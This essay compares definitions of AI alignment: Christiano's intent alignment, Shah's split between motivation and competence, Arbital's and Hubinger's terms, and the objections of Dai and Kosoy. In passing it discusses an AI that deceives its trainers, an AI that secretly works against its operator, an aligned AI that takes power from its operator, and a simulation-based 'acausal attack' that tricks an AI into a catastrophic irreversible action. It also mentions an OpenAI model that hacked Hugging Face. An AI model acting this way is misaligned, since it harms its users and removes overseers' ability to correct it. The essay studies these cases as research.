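# Whether value learning and value protection belong to AI alignment or to a separate competence problem

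## Trying to do what people want, and succeeding at it

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems, especially very capable ones, to act in line with what people want or value. Researchers roughly agree on that definition but disagree about how much the term covers. On a narrow reading, alignment is about an AI's aims, and anyone who can build a system that sincerely tries to help has solved it. On a wide reading, it covers whatever has to go right for advanced AI to turn out well. That includes matters engineers wouldn't normally call defects in the system, such as whether people understand their own values and whether those values hold up under the influence of very persuasive machines.

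### Christiano's definition

The best-known statement of the narrow reading is *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, a short post published on 7 April 2018. In it, Christiano (2018) wrote that an AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". The operator is the person or group whose wishes the AI is there to serve. Paul Christiano had gone to OpenAI after a doctorate in learning theory and eventually ran its language-model alignment team (Filan, 2021). He later settled on the name *intent alignment* for the property he had defined.

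Christiano's model is a human assistant who is trying their hardest to do what H wants. He considers that assistant aligned with H, and he would consider the alignment problem solved if someone built an AI that stood in the same relation to H. The assistant will still get things wrong, and he lists four ways. They may misunderstand an instruction, or be mistaken about what H wants at a particular moment. They may know too little about the world to notice that an action has a bad side effect, such as a weedkiller seeping into the neighbour's well. They may notice the side effect but not know H well enough to realise that H would mind. Or they may accidentally build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one.

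None of this makes the assistant less aligned, because Christiano uses the word to describe motives, not knowledge or ability. An assistant who knew everything about H would be more helpful but no more aligned. The last item on the list is much more serious than the others, though. Misunderstanding an instruction might waste an afternoon of H's time, but building an unaligned AI in good faith could be as bad as anything researchers worry about, so an assistant can be aligned in this sense without being safe. If an assistant cannot recognise H or communicate with H, Christiano doubts that it means anything to ask whether the two are aligned.

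Christiano intends his definition of alignment *de dicto* rather than *de re*, philosophers' terms for two ways of reading a sentence about somebody's aims. Suppose A buys apples for H, thinking H likes them, when in fact H prefers oranges. On the de dicto reading, A is trying to do what H wants, because A's aim is to get whatever H wants and apples are A's best guess. On the de re reading, A is not, because H wants oranges and A is not trying to get oranges. Christiano calls A aligned. He allows that someone could defend the de re reading, but on that reading every mistake about a person's preferences, including a moral or psychological one, becomes a failure of alignment.

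Under the de dicto reading, an aligned AI still has a reason to address its own ignorance, because H presumably has wishes about how A should learn what H wants, and an aligned A tries to follow those too. Before going to the shop, it would weigh how much the choice of fruit matters to H, how sure it already is of H's preference, and how annoying the question would be. It can also misjudge this and fail to ask when it should. So an aligned AI attempts *value learning*, which means finding out what people want, but the definition doesn't guarantee that it will do it well.

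Christiano describes the definition as extremely imprecise, and both halves of it are problematic. "Trying" cannot just mean pursuing whatever objective the training process optimised for. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that people are trying to maximise it. He considers "what H wants" even worse. He counts working out what the phrase means, well enough for it to guide an AI's behaviour, as part of the alignment problem. Yet he also wants a term that keeps alignment separate from "understanding what humans want" and from "solving philosophy". The two remarks are compatible if the first concerns what the phrase means and the second concerns what H actually values. The distinction is a fine one, since it is hard to make "what H wants" usable for a machine without taking some view on what it is for a person to want one thing rather than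 another.

Christiano clarified what he meant by "wants" only in the discussion under the post. A commenter had taken the word to mean what H currently thinks they want, and Christiano replied that he had in mind a "hard-to-define idealization", closer to what H would want after noticing the considerations that matter. He argued that in ordinary English, too, someone who is trying to help you but overlooks a fact that would completely change your mind has made a mistake about what you wanted. This distinction matters a lot when the operator is the one who is confused.

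The harm such mistakes do depends partly on whether anyone can catch them. *Corrigibility* is an AI's disposition to keep its operator informed and able to correct it. Christiano's essay *Corrigibility* uses the word in the broadest sense, in which a corrigible AI also helps its operator clarify their preferences and stay in effective control. Other discussions have often used it for something as narrow as respecting an off-switch.

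### Motivation and competence

In a comment under Christiano's post, Rohin Shah recast the definition as a way of dividing up the work of alignment's ultimate goal, which he wrote is to build AI systems that do what we want. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019) lists him as a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. A common way to split the work is to define the behaviour we want and then figure out how to obtain it, which he called the definition-optimization decomposition. For example, a researcher might try to write down human values in full, as a function that scores outcomes, and give that function to a powerful optimizer. Shah read Christiano as proposing a different division, between building an AI that is trying to do what we want and making that AI competent enough to succeed. Shah preferred this division, chiefly because he thought it puts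 the urgent difficulty in the first part, the AI's motivation.

Suppose a system fetches apples for H, who prefers oranges. Under the definition-optimization split, the system has a good optimizer but a bad definition, and the definition is the part researchers are supposed to settle first. Under the motivation-competence split, if the system was really trying to please H, it has good motivation but lacks competence, which can wait. Mistakes about justice, or about what makes a life go well, are reclassified in the same way. Most of what people do not yet understand about their own values therefore becomes a problem of competence instead of definition.

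Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for his work in cryptography, objected to this split in a reply to Shah. He granted that it could be very useful for breaking a large problem into smaller ones, but he objected that it moves two problems he considers crucial and urgent out of "AI alignment" and into competence, which suggests that they matter less. *Value clarification* is people reaching a better understanding of their own values, with or without an AI's help. *Value protection* is keeping those values from changing in ways their holders would not endorse on reflection, in particular when other AIs try to manipulate them. An AI could sincerely try to help with both, fail at both, and still be aligned in Christiano's sense while the people it serves undergo *value corruption*, coming to want things that they would have rejected with a clearer head, or that lead them away from the correct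 values, if there are any. This leaves open whether a well-meaning AI can take care of these problems as it grows more able, so that researchers may reasonably leave them until later, or whether someone has to solve them, at least in part, before it is safe to rely on such an AI at all.

### Two other definitions

Broad alignment, which is judged by how things turn out, has a reference text in *AI alignment*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the entry in March 2015 and revised it in January 2017. It defines alignment as all research into how to build advanced AI systems "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". "Advanced" and "good" are both placeholders for ideas still under debate. The entry even includes the question of how fast an AI might gain capability once it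 passes certain thresholds, which has nothing to do with anyone's motives.

The image that goes with the definition supports the opposite reading. The term is supposed to suggest pointing an AI in a direction, as one has to point a rocket after building it, and pointing sounds a good deal like motivation. But Yudkowsky also rejects dividing the work into building an advanced AI and then separately causing it to produce good outcomes. He remarks that engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for building bridges that don't fall down. Shah later proposed a somewhat different division, which starts from motivation and adds ability afterwards, but the bridge comparison counts against any plan that treats the two as independent jobs. A related Arbital entry separates "give Alice the apple" from "give Alice what she wants", which is close to Christiano's distinction and also uses an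 apple as the example.

Both definitions are still in use. The AI alignment entry in the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion forum for the field, opened with Yudkowsky's wording as of its last edit in February 2025. Posts on the forum still linked to Christiano's definition in August 2026. One of them was about how to investigate the OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face.

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, tried to have both senses at once by giving each a name. Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology*, calls an agent *impact aligned* if it takes no actions that we would judge to be bad, problematic, dangerous or catastrophic. His *intent alignment* shares its name with Christiano's property and has a different definition, which takes three steps:

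1. Find the agent's *behavioral objective*, the goal that it appears to be pursuing. Hubinger imagines recovering this by perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a procedure that reasons back from what an agent does to the goal that would explain it, with unlimited data to go on.
2. Imagine an agent that pursues this goal without ever making a mistake. Hubinger calls its behaviour the optimal policy for the objective.
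3. Ask whether that flawless agent would be impact aligned. If so, the real agent is intent aligned.

The real agent then differs from the flawless one in *capability robustness*, which is the ability to keep achieving whatever goal its behavior reveals when it meets situations unlike those in its training. Intent alignment and capability robustness together imply impact alignment, though an agent might in principle be impact aligned without both.

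Hubinger divides intent alignment further into *outer alignment*, which is whether the training objective is a good one, and *objective robustness*, which is whether the trained agent's behavioral objective agrees with the training objective. He calls a trained agent a *mesa-optimizer* if it is itself an optimizer with its own goal, and he calls that goal the *mesa-objective*. *Inner alignment* is agreement between the mesa-objective and the training objective. Training a system to maximize paperclips is a failure of outer alignment. A system that deceives its trainers is a failure of inner alignment if it is a mesa-optimizer and of objective robustness if it is not. Both are failures of intent alignment.

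This division looks like Shah's with more parts. A reviewer of the post found that it handles one case badly, that of an AI researcher who means well but is unwittingly building a dangerous AI, which is also the last error on Christiano's list. The researcher has a good goal and so should count as intent aligned, but the outcome is a catastrophe, so they are not impact aligned. By Hubinger's implication, they must lack capability robustness, and the reviewer could not say in what sense they do. One can reply that failing to foresee the result is itself a failure to perform well at one's goal, but this expands "capability" to cover every kind of ignorance, including ignorance of what is good.

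### Five cases

The definitions are easiest to tell apart when applied to particular failures. Christiano calls the fruit-buyer aligned and says an aligned AI can make moral errors, and Hubinger classes deception as a failure of intent. The other classifications below are inferences from the wording of the definitions.

| What the AI does | Christiano | Arbital | Hubinger: impact | Hubinger: intent |
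|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys apples for an operator who prefers oranges | Aligned but mistaken | Part of the problem, if a trivial one | Aligned, unless so small a slip is "problematic" | Depends on which goal its behaviour reveals |
| Misses a moral problem that its operator would care about | Aligned but mistaken | Part of the problem | Not aligned, if we would judge the action bad | Aligned if it slipped; not if its behaviour reveals a goal that ignores such problems |
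| Serves a wish that the operator would drop on reflection | Aligned if it misjudged the wish; doubtful if it knew | Part of the problem, if the result is bad | Depends on whether "we" judge before or after reflecting | Depends on the same thing |
| Fails to stop another AI from manipulating the operator | Aligned, if it was trying to help | Part of the problem | Perhaps aligned: the bad action was another agent's | Aligned, if its goal is sound and it was outmatched |
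| Secretly works against the operator | Not aligned | Part of the problem | Not aligned | Not aligned |

Secret sabotage is the only case that all the definitions classify the same way. It is also what people most often have in mind when they talk about misaligned AI, which may be why the definitions can seem equivalent in conversation.

The fruit row shows the sharpest difference between Christiano and Hubinger. Suppose that training has led an assistant to buy apples for H at every opportunity. The assistant might have the goal of doing what H wants but hold a false belief about H. Or it might just have the goal of getting apples, because its trainers happened to reward apples. Under Christiano's definition, the first assistant is aligned but mistaken, while the second is not aligned because it was never trying to do what H wants.

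Hubinger judges a machine's goal by its behaviour, and the two machines behave identically until H complains. Then the first switches to oranges and the second keeps buying apples. Since Hubinger allows unlimited data, his ideal observer would see the first machine respond to the complaint and would credit it with the goal of pleasing H. So far the definitions agree. But if the first machine has also mislearned how to read H, and takes every complaint for politeness, it will buy apples whatever H says. Christiano allows for errors at this level too, so by his definition the machine is still trying to do what H wants and is still aligned. Its behaviour no longer shows this, and the natural goal to infer from it is "get apples". An agent that pursued that goal perfectly would never bring home an orange. If the choice were about something more important than fruit, the machine would fail Hubinger's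 test of intent but pass Christiano's.

It *may* fail, depending on whether the ideal observer can explain conduct by false beliefs as well as by goals, which Hubinger's definition does not settle. If false beliefs are allowed, the observer could still conclude that the machine wants to please H but is hopelessly wrong about how. If they are not, a mislearned value that no evidence can correct counts as a failure of intent for Hubinger and a failure of competence for Christiano and Shah. This matters beyond the fruit example because complaints are least likely to correct errors about people's deeper values. People often do not notice such errors, or do not agree that they are errors.

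In *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, Abram Demski (2021) traced the trouble to judging a system's intent by what it accomplishes. That makes intent a fact about the system's actual impact, which leaves little reason to distinguish the two. He proposed tying intent to the mesa-objective, the goal inside the system. The assistant that wants to please H and misreads every complaint would then be intent aligned after all, if pleasing H really is its inner goal. This works only if the system has such a goal. One reply to Demski doubted that machine-learning systems will contain anything so well defined, and asked for a notion of intent that also fits a mix of competing heuristics and proxies. Demski's version is closer to what people ordinarily mean by intent, but it is harder to check, since nobody can determine a mesa-objective from a system's behavior in the few situations they have time to test.

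The rows on reflection and manipulation bear on Dai's two problems. An operator, H, may ask for something that they would drop if they thought it through. If "wants" meant H's present wish, an AI that granted it would fit Christiano's definition exactly. In his idealized sense of "wants", the AI has made a mistake, but mistakes are compatible with alignment. If the AI sees that the wish would not survive reflection and grants it anyway, it is hard to describe it as trying to do what H wants in the idealized sense, unless H would also, on reflection, want other people and machines to respect H's decisions, including bad ones. Many people would want that. The phrase "we would judge" creates the same difficulty for Hubinger's impact alignment, because an operator whose values have already shifted may see nothing wrong with the result.

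Hubinger defines impact alignment by the actions an agent takes, so it may not cover protecting people from manipulation by another AI. An AI that stands by while a rival system manipulates its operator has arguably taken no bad action. Unless omissions count, value protection can fall outside impact alignment, which would make the seemingly broader of Hubinger's two terms narrower than Arbital's on this problem. Arbital's definition is worded in terms of good outcomes, so it clearly covers both of Dai's problems, along with a great deal else. In the discussion under his post, Christiano asked whether it would also cover making an AI better at predicting the world, since better predictions tend to lead to better outcomes. Dai thought it would, at least for predictions where a mistake could be catastrophic.

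## Why separate motivation from competence

People can define a word however they like, so the case for Christiano's definition has to be that dividing the work this way helps researchers find and solve the dangerous problems. In the comment that introduced the motivation-competence split, Shah argued that it does, giving six reasons and conceding three drawbacks.

### Shah's reasons

Shah's main reason is that the urgent difficulty lies in motivation. He thinks an AI that is trying to do what we want is much less likely to cause human extinction, though it still could, for example by accidentally building an unaligned successor. If the problem is instead split into definition and optimization, both halves are dangerous, because researchers have to get the definition right and also make sure that the optimizer pursues it robustly.

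Maier, Maier and David (2025) support this complaint. They argue that a trained model will deviate systematically from its objective, however well developers specify it, because the model cannot represent the ideal solution exactly, its data is finite, and its training process is imperfect. They add that developers cannot in practice capture their intent perfectly in a formal objective. If so, both the definition of the objective and its optimization fail. But engineers would presumably have to train a good motive into a system too, and the same errors would affect that training.

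Shah also points out that humans seem to solve the motivation problem. He can easily imagine a person who is really trying to help him, but he can't imagine one who knows how to derive the optimal behavior for his goals, or one who could carry out the optimal behavior for an arbitrary goal. This is decent evidence that good motivation is possible, though the helpful people he has in mind are about as powerful as the people they help.

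There are three more reasons to separate motivation from competence. First, the split applies to systems that are far from optimal, though a program that recognizes handwritten digits is too simple to be "trying" to do anything. Second, it allows an AI and a person to interact while the AI works, which is awkward to include if the AI's goal has to be defined first. Third, researchers had long taken the rival approach of modeling AI systems as *expected utility maximizers*, agents that score every possible outcome and choose the action with the highest probability-weighted average score. Shah thought this work had produced many negative results and few positive ones.

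His remaining reason is that safety degrades more slowly and smoothly when motivation is separated from competence. A slightly wrong definition can lead to a very bad outcome, but he expects that incompetence would cause mostly small problems and that slightly worse motivation wouldn't make a huge difference.

He first concedes that the split is imprecise and informal, while expected utility already has a mathematical framework. Shah later suggested that intent alignment generalizes assistance games, a toy model in which an AI is uncertain what a human wants and learns it by interacting with them. This gives a formal version of one simple case. He also concedes that hardly anyone had worked within the split, so progress might not be possible.

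The last drawback is that many researchers would expect any sufficiently intelligent system to behave like an expected utility maximizer, which would bring the old problems back. Shah doesn't find this compelling because, as he argued in a later essay, one can describe any behavior as maximizing some utility function, so the description alone doesn't show that a system is pursuing goals in the worrying sense.

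### The central argument

Most of the weight rests on Shah's first reason and on the one about smooth degradation. Put together, they make a short argument:

1. A well-motivated AI's mistakes are mostly small.
2. Small flaws in an AI's motivation do limited harm.
3. So the urgent danger lies in AIs whose motivation is badly wrong, and researchers should work on motivation first.

The argument also assumes that a capable AI with badly wrong motivation would be a disaster, which the main critics of the split accept. The argument can locate the danger without claiming that small flaws in motivation are tolerable. But if they weren't tolerable, motivation would have to be as exact as a definition, and the split would lose much of its advantage.

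Leaving one thing out of an objective can make the optimized result worthless. Suppose people care about the product of two things, x and y, which might be a factory's output and the cleanliness of its river. There are 100 units of effort to divide between them, so x + y = 100. The best division is 50 and 50, which is worth 50 × 50 = 2,500. But if the engineers specify only x as the objective, an optimizer will set x to 100, which leaves y at 0 and makes the result worth nothing.

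Testing might not reveal the mistake. If the factory starts at x = 10, the result is worth 900, and a weak optimizer that raises x to 40 increases that value to 2,400. The definition looks fine until a stronger optimizer pushes x past 50. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good guide once someone optimizes for it.

The harm from a small error depends on the kind of error. If the engineers had included both quantities but weighted them badly, and told the optimizer to maximize x^0.6 × y^0.4, it would choose x = 60 and y = 40. That is worth 2,400, a loss of only 4%. Leaving y out altogether ruins the outcome, and people who don't fully understand their own values can easily make this mistake.

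An AI that is trying to do what people want, but wrongly believes that they only want x, would also start raising x. If people complain about the river when x reaches 70, where the result is worth 2,100, the AI learns that it was wrong and moves x back toward 50, so the loss of 400 is temporary. Its belief was exactly as wrong as the engineers' definition, but it treated that belief as a guess about what people want. An AI that only maximizes x would have no reason to stop when people complain, because nothing in its objective refers to complaints.

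This only works if people notice the state of the river, the AI listens, and the damage at 70 is reversible. Shah thought a well-motivated AI would easily see that it shouldn't do anything irreversible and high-impact until people understand their values better. Dai replied that what counts as "irreversible" already depends on what one values. Undoing an action means undoing its effects on the things that matter, and an AI with very little idea of what matters can't identify those effects. For example, someone who cares only about reducing suffering might think every resource should go to preventing space colonization, and therefore see spending on anything else as an irreversible loss.

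Alex Turner, who studies ways of limiting an AI's side effects, disagreed with Dai. He thought one could get a sensible notion of low impact with almost no assumptions about people's true values, by penalizing an AI for changing how well it could achieve even random or simple goals. He cited his own then-unpublished experiments. If this works in general, it would make large well-meant mistakes less common, but the AI could still miss an effect that matters a great deal to its operator and hardly changes its ability to achieve any simple goal.

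### Flaws that correct themselves

Shah was optimistic about slightly flawed motivation because of an idea similar to one in Christiano's essay *Corrigibility*. Christiano argued that corrigible systems occupy a broad *basin of attraction*. He thinks a sufficiently corrigible AI will become more corrigible over time, much as a marble nudged away from the bottom of a bowl rolls back.

The reasoning is that an AI that only roughly knows its operator's preferences can still tell that the operator wants it to know them better. So it will help the operator find its mistakes, and it will try to make any successor it builds share those preferences more exactly. The designers then only have to get close enough for this process to start.

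I expect this to work for many flaws, such as a wrong belief about fruit, but not for a flaw in the disposition to accept correction. An AI that mistakes every complaint for politeness may differ only slightly from one that listens, but nothing corrects it. Christiano granted that some small changes to a mind would push it out of the basin, and thought it was the designers' job to make those changes unlikely. Shah also hedged, noting that a lot depends on what "slightly worse" means for motivation.

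The basin also covers only corrigible AIs, and Christiano doesn't think that every aligned AI is corrigible. His example is an AI that effectively optimizes its operator's long-term values, which the operator has defined indirectly. Such an AI would probably take power from the operator in the short term to expand faster and keep the operator safer. If the definition was slightly off, the operator could no longer correct the definition. So the basin supports a narrower premise than the argument uses: small flaws do limited harm if the AI remains correctable and its operator can recognize them.

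*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith's response to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, offers a different reason to tolerate flaws. It argues that an AI's motivations needn't resemble ours if they lead to safe behavior on the inputs where it could do something dangerous. On this view, the size of a flaw matters less than whether it affects a dangerous decision, so even a slight flaw could be serious.

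### A catastrophic mistake with good intentions

In a review of *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, disputed the other premise, that well-meant mistakes are mostly small. This premise is plausible if competence is a single scale, because an AI below the human level would be too weak to do much damage and one above it would make fewer bad mistakes than we do. But AI systems are often much better than people at some things and worse at others. A well-meaning AI that plans brilliantly but has a flawed way of forming beliefs could carry out a sophisticated plan that is catastrophic for its user.

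In her example, an AI called Alpha comes to believe that it lives in a simulation controlled by another agent, Beta. The simulation would look just like Earth for a while, so nothing Alpha observes rules it out. Alpha expects the simulated world to diverge from the real one at some point, in a way Beta has calculated to make an irreversible action look right. Alpha takes the action, but it is actually on Earth, where the action is disastrous for its user and good for Beta.

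The worry that an intelligent system might believe this comes from how an ideal reasoner might weigh explanations before it has any evidence. The *universal distribution*, a standard theoretical answer, treats every computer program as a possible explanation of what the reasoner observes and gives shorter programs more weight. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a program that is 10 bits shorter starts with 2^10 = 1,024 times the weight. Christiano has argued that some of the favored programs may describe worlds whose inhabitants simulate the reasoner to influence it. Researchers call this an *acausal attack* because the attacker influences the AI through the AI's own reasoning about the attacker, without having to send it a signal.

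Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* applies the worry to an AI that models its programmers and cares about what they really wanted it to do. Such an AI is close to Christiano's idea of an aligned AI. A distant superintelligence could simulate so many copies of it that the AI's best explanation of its experiences would be that it is in a simulation. The superintelligence could then change the facts of the simulation, presumably including what the "programmers" want.

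Not everyone agrees that this is an attack. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes its author's earlier view that the universal distribution was simply reasoning well, and that if it takes seriously the possibility of being in a simulation whose owners will interfere, perhaps we should too. The author later moved some way toward Christiano's position. Even if Alpha's bet was reasonable, a user on Earth would still suffer the consequences.

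Shah agreed that Kosoy's scenario was possible in theory but thought it would be quite surprising, especially if researchers were specifically trying to train corrigible systems. If Alpha can predict that the user would say no, then going ahead isn't corrigible, and he found it hard to call it intent aligned. Kosoy replied that this makes corrigibility an extra condition, which concedes that intent alignment is not enough. Alpha might also fail to predict the refusal, because in the simulated world the user says yes. (Whether Alpha has then made a mistake or adopted a different goal is a further question.)

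Kosoy's remedy is to choose Alpha's starting beliefs so that some actions are safe in the short term, such as doing nothing or asking the user fairly ordinary questions. Alpha would then never have to act without consulting the user under any hypothesis about Beta. She would want to prove a *subjective regret bound*, a limit on how far the AI's expected results fall short of the best achievable, given those beliefs. Shah objected that the proof would depend entirely on the assumption about starting beliefs, and that one could give the same beliefs to an intent-aligned AI. Kosoy agreed that one could, but took this as further evidence that good intentions are not enough by themselves.

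Both of them seem right here. A regret bound doesn't show whether its assumptions are realistic, as Kosoy herself says, so her approach has no automatic advantage in this case. But a good motive doesn't protect the user from Beta either. How an AI forms its beliefs can pose a catastrophic risk, and under the split between motivation and competence, that risk counts as a competence problem.

Flawed beliefs could also have a more ordinary source, which is alignment training itself. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* suggests that training an AI to be aligned with humans may teach it to suppress any philosophical reasoning that casts doubt on whether it should be aligned. Or the AI might claim to be uncertain about ethics but exempt its own values from that uncertainty, which would distort its thinking about AI values in general. If so, work on motivation could produce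 the uneven competence that Kosoy worries about.

Researchers at Anthropic have proposed using the standard formula Error = Bias² + Variance to measure how systematic an AI's errors are. Bias is the part of the error that recurs across attempts, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. This could show whether a model tends to fail in a consistent direction, as Alpha does, or more haphazardly, but not whether a consistent error came from a bad goal or a false belief. A haphazard error can also be a disaster if the action is irreversible.

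### How much the exception matters

Shah's main reply to Kosoy was that he saw no argument that this failure was more likely than an AI optimizing for something people don't want. He said the first very capable AIs might not think about simulations at all, or it might be impossible to construct a convincing enough hypothesis.

He then imagined Kosoy responding that intent alignment might cut the risk from 10% to 3%, while her agenda would cut it from 10% to 1%. He answered that researchers could solve intent alignment first and then work on the AI's starting beliefs to cut the risk from 3% to 1%. With these figures, intent alignment accounts for seven of the nine percentage points of risk reduction, so it makes sense to start there.

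The figures are made up, but they show how an agenda can leave some risk untouched and still be the right one to pursue first. They aren't evidence that intent alignment removes most of the risk, which is the point in dispute. The plan also needs time for the second step. If people deploy a powerful AI as soon as they have solved intent alignment, they run the full 3% risk, three times the risk under Kosoy's agenda.

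Kosoy answered that even an unlikely risk can be urgent if it is severe and might take a long time to address. Beta would in effect give a malicious superintelligence access to our universe, and people had already thought about the problem for some time without finding an easy solution. Shah offered an analogy in which someone will flip a fair coin 21 times and you have to say whether there were more heads than tails. Machine A is easy to build and has a 1% chance of misreading each flip. Machine B is perfect, but you have only a 50% chance of finishing it in time. With machine A, you get the right answer about 97% of the time. If you try to build machine B and guess when it isn't ready, you get the right answer 75% of the time.

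Shah meant the analogy only to illustrate why an easier, less robust plan can be better. It works partly because machine A's errors are random and most of them don't change the majority. An adversary who could corrupt one reading of their choice would reverse the answer whenever the flips split 11 to 10, about a third of the time. Beta is that kind of adversary, so the analogy is reassuring only if an AI's beliefs are unlikely to contain anything like Beta.

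## Whether motivation and competence can be told apart

Shah and Kosoy disagreed about how much harm a well-meaning AI could do by mistake. Settling that requires distinguishing an AI's mistakes from failures that come from its motives, and Wei Dai doubted that this is always possible.

He began with the practical complaint that motivation can't be transferred between systems the way a utility function can. Researchers who had the right utility function could give it to each better optimizer as it was developed. But suppose they build a perfect imitation of a person who sincerely wants to help H. The imitation has the right motive but is only as capable as the person, and there is no obvious way to transfer its motive to a more capable system. The researchers would have to solve the competence problem from scratch for the imitation, or solve both problems together.

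Shah agreed with most of this. He didn't think anyone could formally specify what kind of object a motivation is, so nobody could work on competence without knowing in detail how the motivation problem was solved. He also thought that some systems are too weak to have motivations at all, and that these probably included all systems based on deep learning at the time. But he still thought motivation and competence were distinct. He wrote that the line between them was perhaps less clean than the line between definition and optimization, but not much less.

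### The imitation and the oracle

Dai then tried to make the imitation more capable by giving it an *oracle*, a superintelligent system that answers questions. Things go wrong in four steps:

1. The imitation wants to help H and looks for a question whose answer would be useful.
2. It isn't very careful, and it asks an unsafe question.
3. The question causes the oracle to start optimizing for something harmful.
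4. The oracle's optimization destroys the world.

Dai asked whether this was a failure of motivation, competence, or both. Shah thought it was pretty clearly a failure of competence. The imitation would presumably say it didn't want the world destroyed, and it presumably didn't predict that its question would have that effect.

Dai replied that the oracle case also looks like a failure of motivation, because once the oracle starts its harmful optimization, the system as a whole is no longer trying to do what H wants. Shah could avoid this conclusion by counting only the motives of whichever part acts first. But then failures of inner alignment, such as a trained system that deceives its trainers, would not count as failures of motivation either.

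Dai then asked what would follow if safety researchers worked out in advance which questions are safe to ask. He found it very counterintuitive to say that this would contribute nothing to the system's alignment. Shah answered that he had been talking about the imitation, which was aligned all along, and that a list of safe questions would make it more competent. He regarded the imitation and the oracle together as a system of several agents, and he mostly wouldn't apply the motivation-competence split to such a system. If pressed, he would say that the pair fails on motivation, mainly because it has no single motivation. He didn't think the definition-optimization split handled the case any better.

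Shah's two verdicts are consistent, since one is about the imitation and the other is about the pair. But they mean that the label for the same disaster depends on where one draws the boundary of "the AI", and that boundary is often arbitrary. If an assistant hands part of its work to another model, a user would probably call the whole arrangement one assistant.

Shah's reluctance to apply the split to systems of several agents surprised Dai, because Christiano's own plan for building aligned AI, a training method called *iterated distillation and amplification*, seemed to involve such a system. Dai wrote that with unlimited computing power and data, the method should converge to *HCH* ("humans consulting HCH"), an idealized arrangement in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. If the split doesn't apply to systems of several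 agents, it doesn't apply to HCH either.

Christiano took a different view from Shah. He thought that "trying to do X", to the extent that it is a useful idea, applies to a system of many agents as well as to a single agent. A single agent doesn't necessarily try to do just one thing, either. His example was AIXI, an idealized mathematical agent that seeks reward. He thought AIXI could put a lot of effort into other things, even when it seems to "know" that its actions won't lead to any reward.

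In Christiano's view, the oracle is not aligned when someone asks it a question that causes harmful optimization, and the combined system is not aligned in situations where the imitation would ask such a question. Dai checked what this implied. The system would be aligned while the imitation was still deciding what to ask, and would become unaligned through its own incompetence when the oracle started work on the unsafe question. Alignment would then depend on both the system and its situation, so Dai asked when an AI itself could be called aligned. He suggested that it might be when people can reasonably expect to keep it out of the bad situations for a reasonable time.

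People already talk about human character in roughly this way. We call someone honest if they tell the truth in the situations they are likely to face, even if we suspect they would lie under torture. The AI case is harder because the imitation gets into the bad situation through its own carelessness. To predict whether the pair will stay aligned, we have to predict whether the imitation will ask an unsafe question, which depends on its competence.

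### Coherence as a condition for having a motive

Christiano's more general answer was that some systems are *coherent*, meaning that it makes sense to talk about the one thing they are trying to do, and others are not. A group of agents can be coherent if its members have settled on a Pareto efficient compromise, one that can't be improved for any member without making it worse for another. An incoherent system may be trying to do lots of things at once. Christiano preferred the word "benign" for systems that might be incoherent, and he offered a looser definition of alignment to cover them, under which everything the system is trying to do is what H wants. He wasn't very happy with this definition. He said he usually imagined roughly coherent systems and assumed that if a system was incoherent, some part of it was malign.

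Shah came to roughly this view. He withdrew his blanket statement about multi-agent systems and said instead that Dai's pair is incoherent, so the idea of a motive doesn't apply to it. One can still call the pair unaligned without being able to say what it is trying to do. He thought it plausible that HCH was one of the few coherent multi-agent systems, though he wasn't sure he believed it.

Dai gave a counterexample in which the person at the top of HCH wants to help the user but doesn't understand corrigibility well enough. This person asks for a good approximation of the user's utility function, then asks which action would maximize expected utility under it. Both questions sound helpful, but together they turn a system meant to keep the user in charge into one that maximizes a guess at the user's values. For anyone who didn't find this clearly incoherent, Dai added that people lower down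 in HCH might, through further incompetence, pursue conflicting subgoals.

This is a bigger problem for the split between motivation and competence than the oracle was, because nobody in HCH has a bad motive and no part of it is malign to begin with. Incompetence is enough to make the system incoherent. If a system must be coherent before it can have a single motive, it needs some competence first, so researchers can't finish the work on motivation and leave all of competence for later. Shah could still say that this competence is a small part of the total, since a system may need to know only a little about its own workings to avoid Dai's trap. But the person at the top of HCH would have to know that part from the start.

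### Wrong about the goal, or pursuing another one

Kosoy found the same difficulty in a single system with no oracle attached. In the discussion of her review, she considered an AI that uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a user's *reward function*, a numerical description of what they want. The method relies on assumptions about how people behave. If those assumptions are bad enough, the AI will infer an entirely wrong reward function and act on it. Kosoy asked where the line falls between trying to do what the user wants but being wrong about what that is, and optimizing something completely unrelated to the user's wishes. She suspected that whether an AI counts as intent aligned depends on both the algorithm and how we interpret it.

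There is a mathematical result that bears on this. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, set out to infer what people want from their behavior without assuming that people are rational. They describe a person with two objects:

- a reward function, R, which gives a value between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation;
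- a *planner*, p, which takes a reward function and turns it into a *policy*, a rule that fixes what the person does in every situation.

The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and limitations. A planner p and a reward function R are a possible explanation of the person if p(R) = π, where π is the policy the person follows. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows π perfectly, so it can predict everything the person will do and can't learn anything from more observation. It only has to work out which p and R produced π.

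Behavior alone can't separate an agent's motivation (its reward function) from its competence (its planner). Suppose the agent follows a policy π. A planner that ignores its input and always returns π explains the behavior perfectly when paired with any reward function, so the behavior doesn't rule out any reward function.

Suppose a person eats lunch in the same canteen every day and always picks cake over salad. Here are three explanations:

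| Explanation | Value of cake | Value of salad | How the person chooses | What a helpful AI should serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes cake and chooses well | 1 | 0 | Takes the dish with the higher value | Cake |
| Likes salad and chooses perversely | −1 | 0 | Takes the dish with the lower value | Salad |
| Is indifferent and picks cake by habit | 0 | 0 | Takes cake whatever the values are | Either |

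All three predict cake at every lunch, so watching more lunches wouldn't favor one over another. But they imply different ways to help.

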